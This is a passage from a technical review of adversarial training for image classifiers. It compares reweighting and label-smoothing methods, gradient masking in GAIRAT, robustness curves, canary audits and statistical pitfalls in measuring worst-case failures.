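| MNIST | PGD | 93.95 → 95.22 | 35.32 → 44.96 | 28 → 24 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 95.59 → 95.20 | 52.15 → 66.71 | 20 → 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 49.29 → 49.53 | 11.66 → 13.19 | 7.4 → 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 53.38 → 54.10 | 19.78 → 23.62 | 4.6 → 3.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 22.27 → 22.75 | 9.04 → 11.80 | 2.9 → 2.2 |
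| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 27.90 → 28.16 | 15.33 → 17.79 | 2.1 → 1.8 |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from changed margins, because the number of failures hardly changed. If the TRADES network's sampling ratio had stayed at 4.6, its higher uniform accuracy would have raised weighted accuracy only to about 20.2%. The lower ratio accounts for the other 3.4 points.

As before, a lower ratio may mean only that the network is less confident. Narrowing the gap between the margins of surviving and failing images by about 13% would lower the ratio this much, even if no more images survived. Some loss of confidence wouldn't be surprising, since the weights do little to raise the network's confidence on images it already gets right.

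The gain is at least unlikely to be due to chance, since it grew each time Zeng and colleagues raised α in training. The CIFAR-10 TRADES network's weighted accuracy was 20.29% at α = 0.1, 21.46% at 1, 22.68% at 1.5 and 23.62% at 2.

The result for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network is harder to interpret. The main results list a training α of 2, but the appendix gives the same accuracies for an α of 0.1, which is probably the true value. At 0.1, no image can count more than 1.22 times as much as any other, so it's surprising that the weights would make a difference of 1.5 points.

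### The gain under a different attack

Zeng and colleagues also ran their margin-based version of PGD against the reweighted CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the results for the TRADES networks, with accuracy in per cent. The non-uniform attacker has an α of 1.

| α in training | Uniform, usual loss | Uniform, margin loss | Non-uniform, usual loss | Non-uniform, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
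| No weights | 53.38 | 49.50 | 33.36 | 25.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.10 | 50.34 | 34.03 | 26.14 |
| 1 | 54.05 | 49.66 | 34.90 | 25.59 |
| 1.5 | 53.91 | 48.98 | 35.62 | 25.49 |
| 2 | 54.10 | 48.95 | 36.36 | 25.70 |

Under the usual attack, training with α = 2 improved weighted accuracy by 3 points. Under the margin attack, it improved weighted accuracy by 0.06 points, and uniform accuracy was half a point lower than with unweighted training.

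The margin attack's advantage over the usual attack also grew as the training weights got stronger. It lowered uniform accuracy by 3.9 points more than the usual attack on the network trained without weights, and by 5.2 points more on the network trained with α = 2. So the weights seem to have made the usual attack less effective without making the network more robust. Zeng and colleagues ran the margin attack only with a test α of 1, but there is little reason to expect the larger gain at a test α of 2 to survive it any better. The PGD-trained network, however, kept 0.9 points of its 1.4-point gain when tested with the margin attack.

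Another test let the attacker choose any weights within a chi-squared budget to maximize the average loss. The network trained with α = 2 had a lower loss than the ordinary one at every budget. This is only weak evidence that the reweighted training helped, because a network that makes the same mistakes less confidently also has a lower loss. If the attacker instead used a budget of 1 to target failures directly, the networks' uniform accuracies under the usual attack imply that accuracy would be 3.5% on the ordinary network and 4.3% on the reweighted one. Their uniform accuracies under the margin attack imply zero on both.

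### Other ways to set the weights

Researchers have proposed many other weights since 2020. They differ in how they measure fragility and in which part of the loss they multiply.

- *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, counts how many PGD steps an image withstands before the network misclassifies it. Fewer steps mean a larger weight.
- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, use margins between class probabilities, as Zeng and colleagues do. A margin can distinguish between two images that fail at the same PGD step.
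- Sow and colleagues give each image a weight proportional to $e^{L/r}$, where $L$ is its loss after the attack and $r$ is the price of departing from equal weights. With the usual loss and $r = 1$, the weight is one divided by the probability of the correct label, so an image at 0.05 counts ten times as much as one at 0.50. As $r$ approaches zero, the single worst image gets all the weight, which makes training unstable.
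- MART, a method from 2020, leaves the main loss unweighted and applies its weights to a penalty for changes in the network's predictions under attack. The weight is one minus the probability of the correct label on the clean image.
- Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, weight the same kind of penalty, but use the probability after the attack. If the network gives a truck a probability of 0.90 before the attack and 0.20 after it, MART's weight is 0.1 and theirs is 0.8.

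GAIRAT's weights are by far the most extreme. With ten PGD steps, one version of its formula is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(5\,(1 - 2\kappa/10)\right)}{2},$$

where κ is the number of steps the image withstands. An image that fails after three steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that fails after seven gets 0.02, and one that withstands all ten gets about 0.00005. The most fragile images can therefore count over 20,000 times as much as the sturdiest, compared with at most 55 times for Zeng and colleagues' weights at α = 2.

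The argument for such weights is about capacity, or how much a network of a given size can learn. A large network can fit every training image in ordinary training, but adversarial training requires it to fit the whole neighbourhood of each image, and even large networks were far from doing so after 100 passes through the data. As training goes on, more images withstand the attack, and GAIRAT's designers argue that these come to dominate the loss and leave too little capacity for the fragile ones. They start with equal weights because a network that has learned little can't yet show which images are fragile.

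The usual loss already puts more emphasis on images the network gets wrong. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* argues that this isn't enough because an adversarially trained network learns to avoid very high losses, which makes the loss less useful for distinguishing important images from unimportant ones.

In the first results, training a large network on CIFAR-10 with GAIRAT instead of ordinary adversarial training raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

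### Gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking when it makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The network then looks robust to any attack that follows the gradient of the usual loss, but an attacker who searches in another way can still fool it.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found this problem with a small change to PGD. While building the perturbation, they multiplied the network's raw class scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities. This leaves every prediction unchanged because the same class still has the highest score, but GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change made the attack weaker against ordinary adversarial training, which scored 46.73% under normal PGD and 52.61% under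 the scaled version. Each network's lower score is the fairer measure of its robustness, and on that basis GAIRAT was about three points worse than the method it was supposed to improve.

Hitaj and colleagues explain that scaling the scores restores a stronger gradient. The gradient's direction probably matters too. When PGD raises the usual loss, it pushes the image towards every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, its closest rival has 0.9, and the other eight classes have 0. The rival gets only 24% of the push, and the rest goes towards classes that the image is unlikely to reach. With all scores multiplied by 10, the rival gets 99.9%.

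This would explain why the attack improved when the probabilities became more extreme. It would also fit GAIRAT's weights, since an image still classified correctly after all ten steps has almost no influence on training, so training does little to make the network more confident about it. More PGD steps wouldn't help an attack that moves in a poor direction, and even 200 steps barely changed GAIRAT's measured accuracy.

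Later tests with AutoAttack confirmed the problem. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for a large network on CIFAR-10, as percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training | No attack | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| GAIRAT | 85.44 | 67.27 | 46.41 |
| MART | 83.17 | 57.84 | 51.84 |
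| Yang and colleagues' method | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 |

GAIRAT was almost ten points better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but over seven points worse under AutoAttack. Its results under the two attacks differed even more on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where it scored 70.29% under PGD and 38.26% under AutoAttack. MART also did worse than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but slightly better on CIFAR-100.

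GAIRAT's designers acknowledge that it can't defend equally well against all attacks, and argue that nobody should expect a defence trained against one attack to do so. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the robustness claim, because a white-box attacker can choose the attack that works best.

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) also finds that the earlier reweighting methods don't achieve significant robustness against stronger attacks. It proposes weights based on how vulnerable each clean image is, and reports that these improve adversarial training without the same loss of robustness. Sow and colleagues report an overall gain of 3.5% on CIFAR-10, mostly on vulnerable images. They measured this gain with PGD, so GAIRAT's history is a good reason to be cautious about it.

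### A reweighting method that held up better

Yang and colleagues' method slightly improved accuracy under AutoAttack, from 54.31% with TRADES to 55.15%. They also used label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Without label smoothing, their method still reached 55.01%, while TRADES with label smoothing reached 54.66%. The weights therefore seem to account for most of the gain.

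To see which images benefited, they sorted the test images into groups by the probability that an ordinary adversarially trained network assigned to the correct label after an attack. They then counted how many images in each group were still classified correctly under attack with each method.

| Probability of the correct label | TRADES, 10-step PGD | New method, 10-step PGD | MART, AutoAttack | New method, AutoAttack |
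|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | 150 | 148 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | 729 | 865 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | 962 | 984 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | 3,515 | 3,530 |

Compared with TRADES, the most fragile group had the largest relative gain, 12.6%. But that gain was measured with ten-step PGD. Of the 357 images in that group that withstood PGD with this method, only 148 also withstood AutoAttack, if the two counts refer to the same network. Compared with MART under AutoAttack, nearly all the improvement was in the group between 0.3 and 0.5, and there was none in the most fragile group. Training may be able to protect moderately fragile images but do very little for the most fragile ones.

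### Training aimed at the weakest class

The weights can also apply to whole classes. When Pethick and colleagues sampled weak CIFAR-10 classes more often, robust accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the worst class and fell by 1.3 points on average. If the same class was worst with and without the extra sampling, the other nine lost an average of about 2.4 points.

Yang and colleagues' weights helped the weakest class even though the weights didn't target any class, probably because weak classes contain more fragile images. Compared with TRADES, their method raised worst-class accuracy under ten-step PGD from 27.10% to 31.05% and average accuracy from 57.38% to 59.32%. On clean images, it raised worst-class accuracy from 67.10% to 74.51%.

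Better average robustness doesn't always help the weakest class. In the same comparison, HAT, a method that adds training images to keep margins from growing too large, scored 57.92% on average, slightly higher than TRADES, but only 24.20% on the worst class.

### The case for giving hard images less weight

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue for almost the opposite of reweighting. They call a training image hard if the network often misclassifies its clean version during training, and claim that adversarial training can fit such images only by memorizing their labels.

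In their simplest experiment, they removed some of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attack is A³, a strong attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack.

| Training images | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

These results don't fit GAIRAT's explanation well. If easy images were crowding out the fragile ones, removing 10,000 easy images should have improved robustness, but robustness fell by about two points. Removing the hardest images raised robustness by 1.6 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points.

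Both papers start from the same observation. Partway through adversarial training, the trainer usually cuts the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step. After that, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. GAIRAT's designers attribute the fall to the growing number of images that withstand the attack. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed at this point, and that test accuracy began to fall just as the network started to fit the hard ones.

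Three further experiments support the idea that the network memorizes hard images:

- When Lee and colleagues trained with the 5,000 hardest images, the network could reach 100% accuracy on them under attack. When they left these images out of training, it scored 0% on them.
- They adversarially trained a network on only the 10,000 hardest images. It scored 8.68% under attack, slightly worse than guessing, while a network trained on the 10,000 easiest scored 39.56%. With ordinary training, the two sets were almost equally useful, giving 77.60% and 78.46% on clean images.
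- They gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Robust accuracy at the end of training barely changed, from 46.07% to 45.67%, but removing those images raised it to 48.81%.

The result with random labels is the most persuasive evidence, because it suggests that the network learns almost nothing about robustness from the correct labels of these images. The 0% result is less surprising, given that Lee and colleagues picked images that networks kept getting wrong. A network that had never seen them was likely to do badly.

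### What the theorems prove

Lee and colleagues also prove that an attack increases the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. They use a classifier with two classes and a straight boundary, and measure difficulty by the size of the loss gradient. If all inputs have about the same length, difficulty is proportional to $1/(1+e^{d})$ for an image at distance $d$ on the correct side of the boundary. An attack of size ε replaces $d$ with $d - \varepsilon$. For example, a hard image at distance 1 and an easy one at distance 4 have difficulties of 0.27 and 0.02 without an attack, and 0.50 and 0.05 when ε is 1, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45. The theorem holds as long as ε is less than the average of the two distances.

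Two other theorems by Lee and colleagues describe the effect of adding hard examples to a training set. In this model, normal examples have one strong feature, which survives an attack, and many weak features, which don't. Hard examples lack the strong feature and instead have a "memorization feature", which looks strong in training but is weak in new data. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples, adversarial training ignores the weak features and relies on the strong and memorization features in the ratio $m$ to $n$. The theorems show that as $n$ grows, accuracy under attack falls on both kinds of example, while clean accuracy falls on normal examples and rises on hard ones.

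These two theorems are weaker support than they seem. The classifier adds a constant $b$ to its score, and the proofs assume that $b$ isn't zero. The whole effect comes from $b$, which matters more on normal examples as the network relies less on the strong feature. But the two classes are mirror images and equally common, so the natural value of $b$ is zero, in which case adding hard examples changes none of the four accuracies. Even when $b$ isn't zero, a training set with 20% hard examples makes it only about 3% more important on normal examples than a set with none. The experiments are much better evidence that hard images do harm.

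### Softening the labels of hard images

Robustness improved as Lee and colleagues removed hard images from the training set, but began to decline once they had removed about 20% of the set. The best cutoff also changed with the perturbation limit. They therefore kept all the images and applied more label smoothing to the harder ones.

For CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps its normal target, a probability of 1 for the correct label. The hardest gets a target of 0.5, with the other 0.5 split equally between the nine wrong labels. The other images get targets in between, based on how often the network misclassified them in the first 90 passes through the data.

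The table gives accuracy under A³ in per cent, with PGD adversarial training as the starting point.

| Images | No smoothing | Same smoothing for all | More smoothing for hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| SVHN | 35.20 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| STL-10 | 33.12 | 32.05 | 34.75 |

On CIFAR-10 the method lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 87.19% to 87.13%. Smoothing every label by the same average amount had little effect there, so it matters which images get the smoothing. The method also raised TRADES from 54.08% to 55.19%.

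Gradient masking is a risk here too. On SVHN, accuracy rose by almost 24 points under PGD, from 52.88% to 76.53%, but by only about 7 points under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the PGD result resembles gradient masking, so the A³ result is more reliable.

### Can both views be right?

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because "fragile" and "hard" describe different things. A clear photograph of a cat can be fragile because it is close to the boundary with "dog". A hard image is one that the network keeps misclassifying even without an attack, perhaps because it is mislabelled or looks nothing like the rest of its class. Both kinds of image can have low margins, so a low margin isn't enough to tell them apart. Zeng and colleagues give the largest weights to images with the most negative margins, and GAIRAT gives large weights to images that the network misclassifies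 without any attack, so both methods emphasize the images that Lee and colleagues think do harm.

A compromise would give the most weight to images that the network gets right when clean but wrong under attack, and less weight to images it never learns. Yang and colleagues' counts offer some support for this, because almost all of their improvement over MART under AutoAttack was among moderately fragile images.

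What the weight multiplies may also matter. A larger weight on the usual loss pushes the network harder to learn an image's label, even if the label is wrong. A larger weight on the TRADES penalty only pushes it to keep its predictions steady around the image, whatever they are. That could be why Yang and colleagues' weights still helped against AutoAttack when GAIRAT's didn't.

The methods can also be combined. MART penalizes unsteady predictions more heavily on images the network is unsure of, while label smoothing makes the training labels of hard images less confident. When Lee and colleagues added their label smoothing to MART, accuracy under A³ rose from 52.19% to 53.18%.

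The effect also depends on how precisely the attacker can choose inputs. If the attacker can pick out individual failures, worst-case accuracy depends only on how many there are. With a sampling cap of 2, the gain from 51.80% to 54.03% on CIFAR-10 would raise worst-case accuracy from 3.6% to 8.1%, even though Lee and colleagues achieved that gain by putting less emphasis on the hardest training images. If the attacker can choose only a class, and most of the hard training images are cats, softening their labels could lower accuracy on cats further while the average improves. Lee and colleagues' main results are averages, so they don't show whether this happens.

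A direct test would train four copies of one network, with and without extra weight on moderately fragile images, and with and without softer labels for hard ones. Testing all four with AutoAttack, and reporting results for the worst class and the most fragile images separately, would show whether the benefits of the two methods add together. Checking the labels of the hardest images by hand would also help, because removing a mislabelled image affects a defender very differently from giving up on a difficult but valid one.

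## How can a tester find the weaknesses that an average hides?

Robust accuracy at one perturbation limit doesn't show whether the failing images fail after tiny changes or only near the limit, or whether most of them belong to one class. A tester can find out by recording the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image and by scoring each class separately. Jung and Szyller go further and plant mislabelled images in the training set. Their audit produces striking failure rates, but these probably reflect how weakly a network learns wrong labels more than what an attacker could do to it.

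### Two networks with the same robust accuracy

Suppose a tester attacks two networks using the same ten images, five of cats and five of trucks. The table gives the smallest change, in colour levels out of 255, that fools each network on each image.

| Network | Cats | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 1, 1, 2, 3, 12 | 10, 12, 14, 16, 20 |
| Even | 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 | 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 |

With a limit of 8, an attacker can fool either network on four images, so both have a robust accuracy of 60%. Most other measures differ between the two networks.

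| Measure | Uneven | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, limit of 4 | 60% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, limit of 8 | 60% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy, limit of 11 | 50% | 10% |
| Mean smallest perturbation | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Accuracy on the worst class, limit of 8 | 20% | 60% |
| Attacker picks any image, cap of 2, limit of 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Attacker picks only the class, cap of 2, limit of 8 | 20% | 60% |
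| Attacker picks any image, cap of 2, limit of 4 | 20% | 100% |

The sampling cap does not distinguish the networks when the attacker can pick any image and the perturbation limit is 8, because the worst case then depends only on robust accuracy. It does at a smaller limit, or when the attacker can choose only a class. A tester who reports accuracy at several caps, such as 2, 5 and 10, should therefore do so at more than one perturbation limit and state what the attacker can choose.

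### Robustness curves

If $d_i$ is the smallest perturbation that fools the network on image $i$, the share of images that survive a limit of ε is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[d_i > \varepsilon\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Plotting this for every ε gives a robustness curve, and the usual robust accuracy is one point on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testers, recommended such curves and pointed out that they take little extra work. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation gives the whole curve once the tester sorts the results. With PGD, the tester can search for the smallest limit at which each image fails. Yet *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers at three leading conferences gave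 results for only one limit.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, drew curves for 30 robust networks, using 1,000 images for each. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at different l2 limits, and 17 moved by at least five places. At the standard limit of 0.5, one network trained against l-infinity attacks kept 71.1% accuracy and another trained against three norms at once kept 58.9%, but the order reversed at larger limits. Such reversals seem rarer for the l-infinity norm, where the researchers found only one beyond the standard limit.

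An attack can miss the smallest perturbation but can't find one smaller than the true minimum, so a longer search can only lower the curve. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network without searching longer if its curve after a short search is already below an established network's curve after a long one. A stronger attack might also lower the established network's curve.

They also reduce each curve to a single score based on the area under it. But that area is the mean, across images, of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, with already misclassified images counted as zero, so very sturdy images can offset very fragile ones. In the example above, the uneven network has the higher mean even though a change of one level makes it fail on two cats.

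The same problem has distorted research on randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius, the distance within which no l2 perturbation can change the answer. Researchers often compare networks by their average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that this average strongly favours easy images. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the share of noisy copies classified correctly from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to an image's radius as raising it from zero to 76%. The training methods with the best averages did worse on hard images than simple training on noisy images. Sun and colleagues then set a record average on CIFAR-10, partly by removing hard images from the training set. They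 recommend publishing the whole distribution of radii instead of the average.

### The canary audit

A canary is an example that a tester plants in the training data to see how the trained model treats it. Jung and Szyller test a defence in four steps:

1. Train a reference network on the normal training set. For each image it classifies correctly, find the runner-up, the wrong label with the highest score.
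2. Choose the images that seem closest to the boundary between the correct label and the runner-up.
3. Change the labels of those images to the runner-up, leave the images themselves alone, and train a new network with the defence.
4. Take the canaries to which the new network gives the planted label. Run 20 steps of PGD towards the original label, with limits from 1/255 to 8/255, and record the smallest limit that restores it.

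To choose images in step 2, they compute

$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1,$$

where $m$ is the difference between the network's raw scores for the correct label and the runner-up. The second term estimates how far an attacker could lower that difference within the limit, assuming it changes in a straight line. If $m$ is 2, the gradient's absolute values add up to 100 and ε is 8/255, then $s$ is about −1.1, which suggests that an attack would succeed. The images with the lowest values become canaries.

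The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 canaries, 1% of the training set. Ordinary attack success is the percentage of correctly classified test images that PGD made the model misclassify with perturbations of up to 8/255. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored | All canaries restored |
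|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 51.31 | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 | 61.4 |
| MART | 52.72 | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 | 71.4 |
| TRADES | 49.79 | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 | 63.0 |

With PGD adversarial training, a perturbation of 4/255 restored 61.13% of the learned canaries. The results were fairly stable across three training runs, with the share restored at 8/255 ranging from 88.45% to 91.10% for PGD training and from 60.99% to 66.46% for TRADES. Using a different reference network replaced about three-quarters of the canaries but hardly changed the result.

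Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit reveals differences between defences that robust accuracy doesn't show. But TRADES looks much better than PGD training only when canaries the network never learned are excluded. As a share of all 500 canaries, their results are almost equal. Which defence does better also depends on the network design. On an EfficientNet, the PGD attack restored 99.04% of learned canaries with TRADES and 93.08% with PGD training.

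They also audited two certified defences: randomized smoothing, whose guarantee holds only with high probability, and CROWN-IBP, which calculates bounds on how far a perturbation can move the network's outputs.

| Defence | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored | Mean radius, ordinary images | Mean radius, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing (l2) | 8.25% | 46.80% | 26.92% | 0.449 | 0.061 |
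| CROWN-IBP (l-infinity) | 15.25% | 32.80% | 31.71% | 0.0459 | 0.0090 |

No attack restored a canary within its certified radius, so the guarantees held. But they were much weaker for canaries, and about 4.6% of the canaries audited under CROWN-IBP had a certified radius of zero.

In a further version, Jung and Szyller moved the canaries closer to the boundary and retrained the network. After two rounds, the share restored rose from 64.29% to 73.81% for TRADES and from 26.92% to 41.75% for randomized smoothing.

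### What does restoring a canary measure?

Restoring a canary turns a wrong answer into a right one, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants. The comparison of 91.10% with 36.82% is also between hand-picked training images near the boundary and all the test images that the network classifies correctly, so a large gap would be likely even if the planted labels had no effect.

Jung and Szyller's own control experiment supports this doubt. For each canary, they found an ordinary training image of the same class with a similar value of $s$ and left its label unchanged. The network trained with PGD gave the runner-up label to 119 of these 500 images. PGD restored the correct label for 118 of the 119, with a mean perturbation of 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries. The images with unchanged labels were therefore even easier to restore than the canaries.

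Jung and Szyller take this to mean that vulnerable images already exist in the training data and that relabelling makes their failures easier to observe. That seems right, but these failures are wrong answers that a small change corrects. The experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could fool the network on the control images it got right.

In another experiment, they put several copies of each canary in the training set for PGD adversarial training.

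| Copies of each canary | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 65.88% | 51.19% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 65.60% | 51.44% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 47.60% | 49.93% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 35.88% | 49.46% |

The more often the network saw a wrong label, the harder that label was to undo. The restoration rate doesn't reliably measure vulnerability to attack, because with ten copies it would suggest a far more robust network, yet robust accuracy fell by two points. PGD also restored the original label just as often when the canaries were never in the training set, as the first row shows. It's unclear why a single copy gave 25.0% learned and 65.60% restored here, when the main experiment gave 67.40% and 91.10% with apparently similar canaries.

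Earlier research found that adversarial training often resists wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that it avoids memorizing some of them, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, found that mislabelled training images tend to need few PGD steps to attack. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that PGD adversarial training can fail to fit random labels, while TRADES can fit them. This matches the audit, in which TRADES learned 98% of the planted labels and PGD training only 67%. The lower restoration rate for TRADES may therefore mean that it memorizes mistakes more thoroughly, which would not be a reason to prefer it.

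A more direct test would leave the training labels alone, use a reference network to pick test images with low $s$, and attack those that the defended network classifies correctly. If the network then misclassified far more than 37% of them, an attacker could use that weakness.

### The comparison with privacy auditing

Jung and Szyller took the idea from tests of whether a model reveals whose data it was trained on. Early tests measured an attacker's average success at guessing whether a record was in the training data, which made the risk look small. Later tests concentrated on unusual records, where an attacker could be much more confident. Auditors also plant canaries to test differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model.

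That limit applies to every record, however strange, so a canary that exceeds it proves that something is wrong. Robust accuracy sets no such limit for mislabelled images. Jung and Szyller acknowledge that a single failure can't disprove an average and that their audit doesn't show how a classifier handles a typical image. They also note that ordinary defences have no guarantee that holds regardless of the data and the trained model, so an audit can test only a particular case. The comparison is closer for certified defences, because one successful attack inside a certified radius would disprove the certificate.

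The researchers kept the attack, norm and defence settings fixed in their tests and assumed a white-box attacker. They left black-box attacks, and defences that try to clean perturbed inputs, to future work.

### Few images are in the tail

The images that fail after the smallest changes are rare, so a test set may contain only a handful. If 0.1% of images fail at a limit of 1/255, a test set of 10,000 will contain ten on average, but could easily contain six or fifteen. A set of 1,000 would contain none about 37% of the time.

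If none of $N$ test images fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ (with 95% confidence). For 1,000 images that is 0.3%, which an attacker with a sampling cap of 10 could raise to 3%. The smallest perturbation that fools the network on any test image is a poor summary because it tends to fall as the test set grows. A low percentile, such as the perturbation that fools the network on 1% of images, is more comparable between tests, though with 1,000 images it rests on only ten failures.

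Planting canaries gives a tester more cases to study but doesn't show how common such cases are. The model may also learn very few of them. When Jung and Szyller chose both the canaries and their wrong labels at random, a model trained with PGD adversarial training learned only 15 of the 500. PGD restored 12 of those 15, or 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 96%.

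A tester can also fit a curve to the common cases and extend it to the rare ones. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues didn't rely on attacks but used software that can prove an image is safe from perturbations up to a given size. For 11 of 12 handwritten-digit networks, the safe perturbation sizes were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. But most of the adversarially trained networks didn't fit that pattern, so extending the curve would be riskiest for the networks whose robustness matters most. Their goodness-of-fit test is also worse at detecting a poor fit at the ends of a distribution, where the rare cases lie, than in the middle.

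Class scores have a similar problem. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a network's true robust accuracy were exactly 50% on every class, the worst of the 100 classes would still score about 37% on average, by chance alone. With CIFAR-10's ten classes of 1,000 test images, the worst would score about 48%. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the average of the worst 10% of classes for datasets with few images per class. That helps, but in the CIFAR-100 example this average would still be about 41%.

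Testers can also look for weak classes without running attacks, using the margin-based scores of Shah and colleagues. The overall ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 networks by these scores had a correlation of 0.871 with RobustBench's ranking. Testers could use the scores to decide quickly which classes to attack more thoroughly.

### Choosing and scoring on separate runs

Many attacks start from a random perturbation, so they may succeed on an image in one run and fail in the next. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) measures how hard it is to find a successful perturbation for each image when the attacker can search only in certain directions. If few directions work, a short attack will often miss them.

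A tester who uses the same runs to pick the weakest images and to score them tends to overestimate how weak those images are. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success on every one of 1,000 images. A tester attacks each image five times and picks the 100 with the most successes. In those runs, the attack will have succeeded on the chosen images about 67% of the time. In new runs on the same 100 images, the attack will succeed about 30% of the time, because they were never weaker than the rest.

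The error can be much larger for language models. If each of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and a tester sends each one ten times, about four requests will produce at least two harmful answers. Those four would seem to have a failure rate of 20% or more.

To correct for luck in the attack, a tester can choose the images in one set of runs, fix the list, and score it with new random starts. A claim about a type of image, such as "cats are the weakest class", also needs new images. A tester can choose the worst class on half the test set and score it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. Li, Namkoong and Xia use a version of this to estimate performance on the worst-off part of a population, and *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) does the same for treatment effects.

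In the CIFAR-100 example, this would give the correct answer of 50% on average. When classes do differ, it tends to be slightly optimistic, because the class that looks worst on half the data may not be the worst one. Picking and scoring the worst class on the same data is too pessimistic, so it makes sense to report both results.

None of this applies if the tester only needs to know whether an adversarial example exists. An attacker who finds a perturbation that fools an ordinary image classifier can reuse it, so the tester should count an image as broken if any run succeeds. Separate scoring matters when the attacker must start over each time, when the model's answers are random, or when the tester wants to draw conclusions about images outside the test set.
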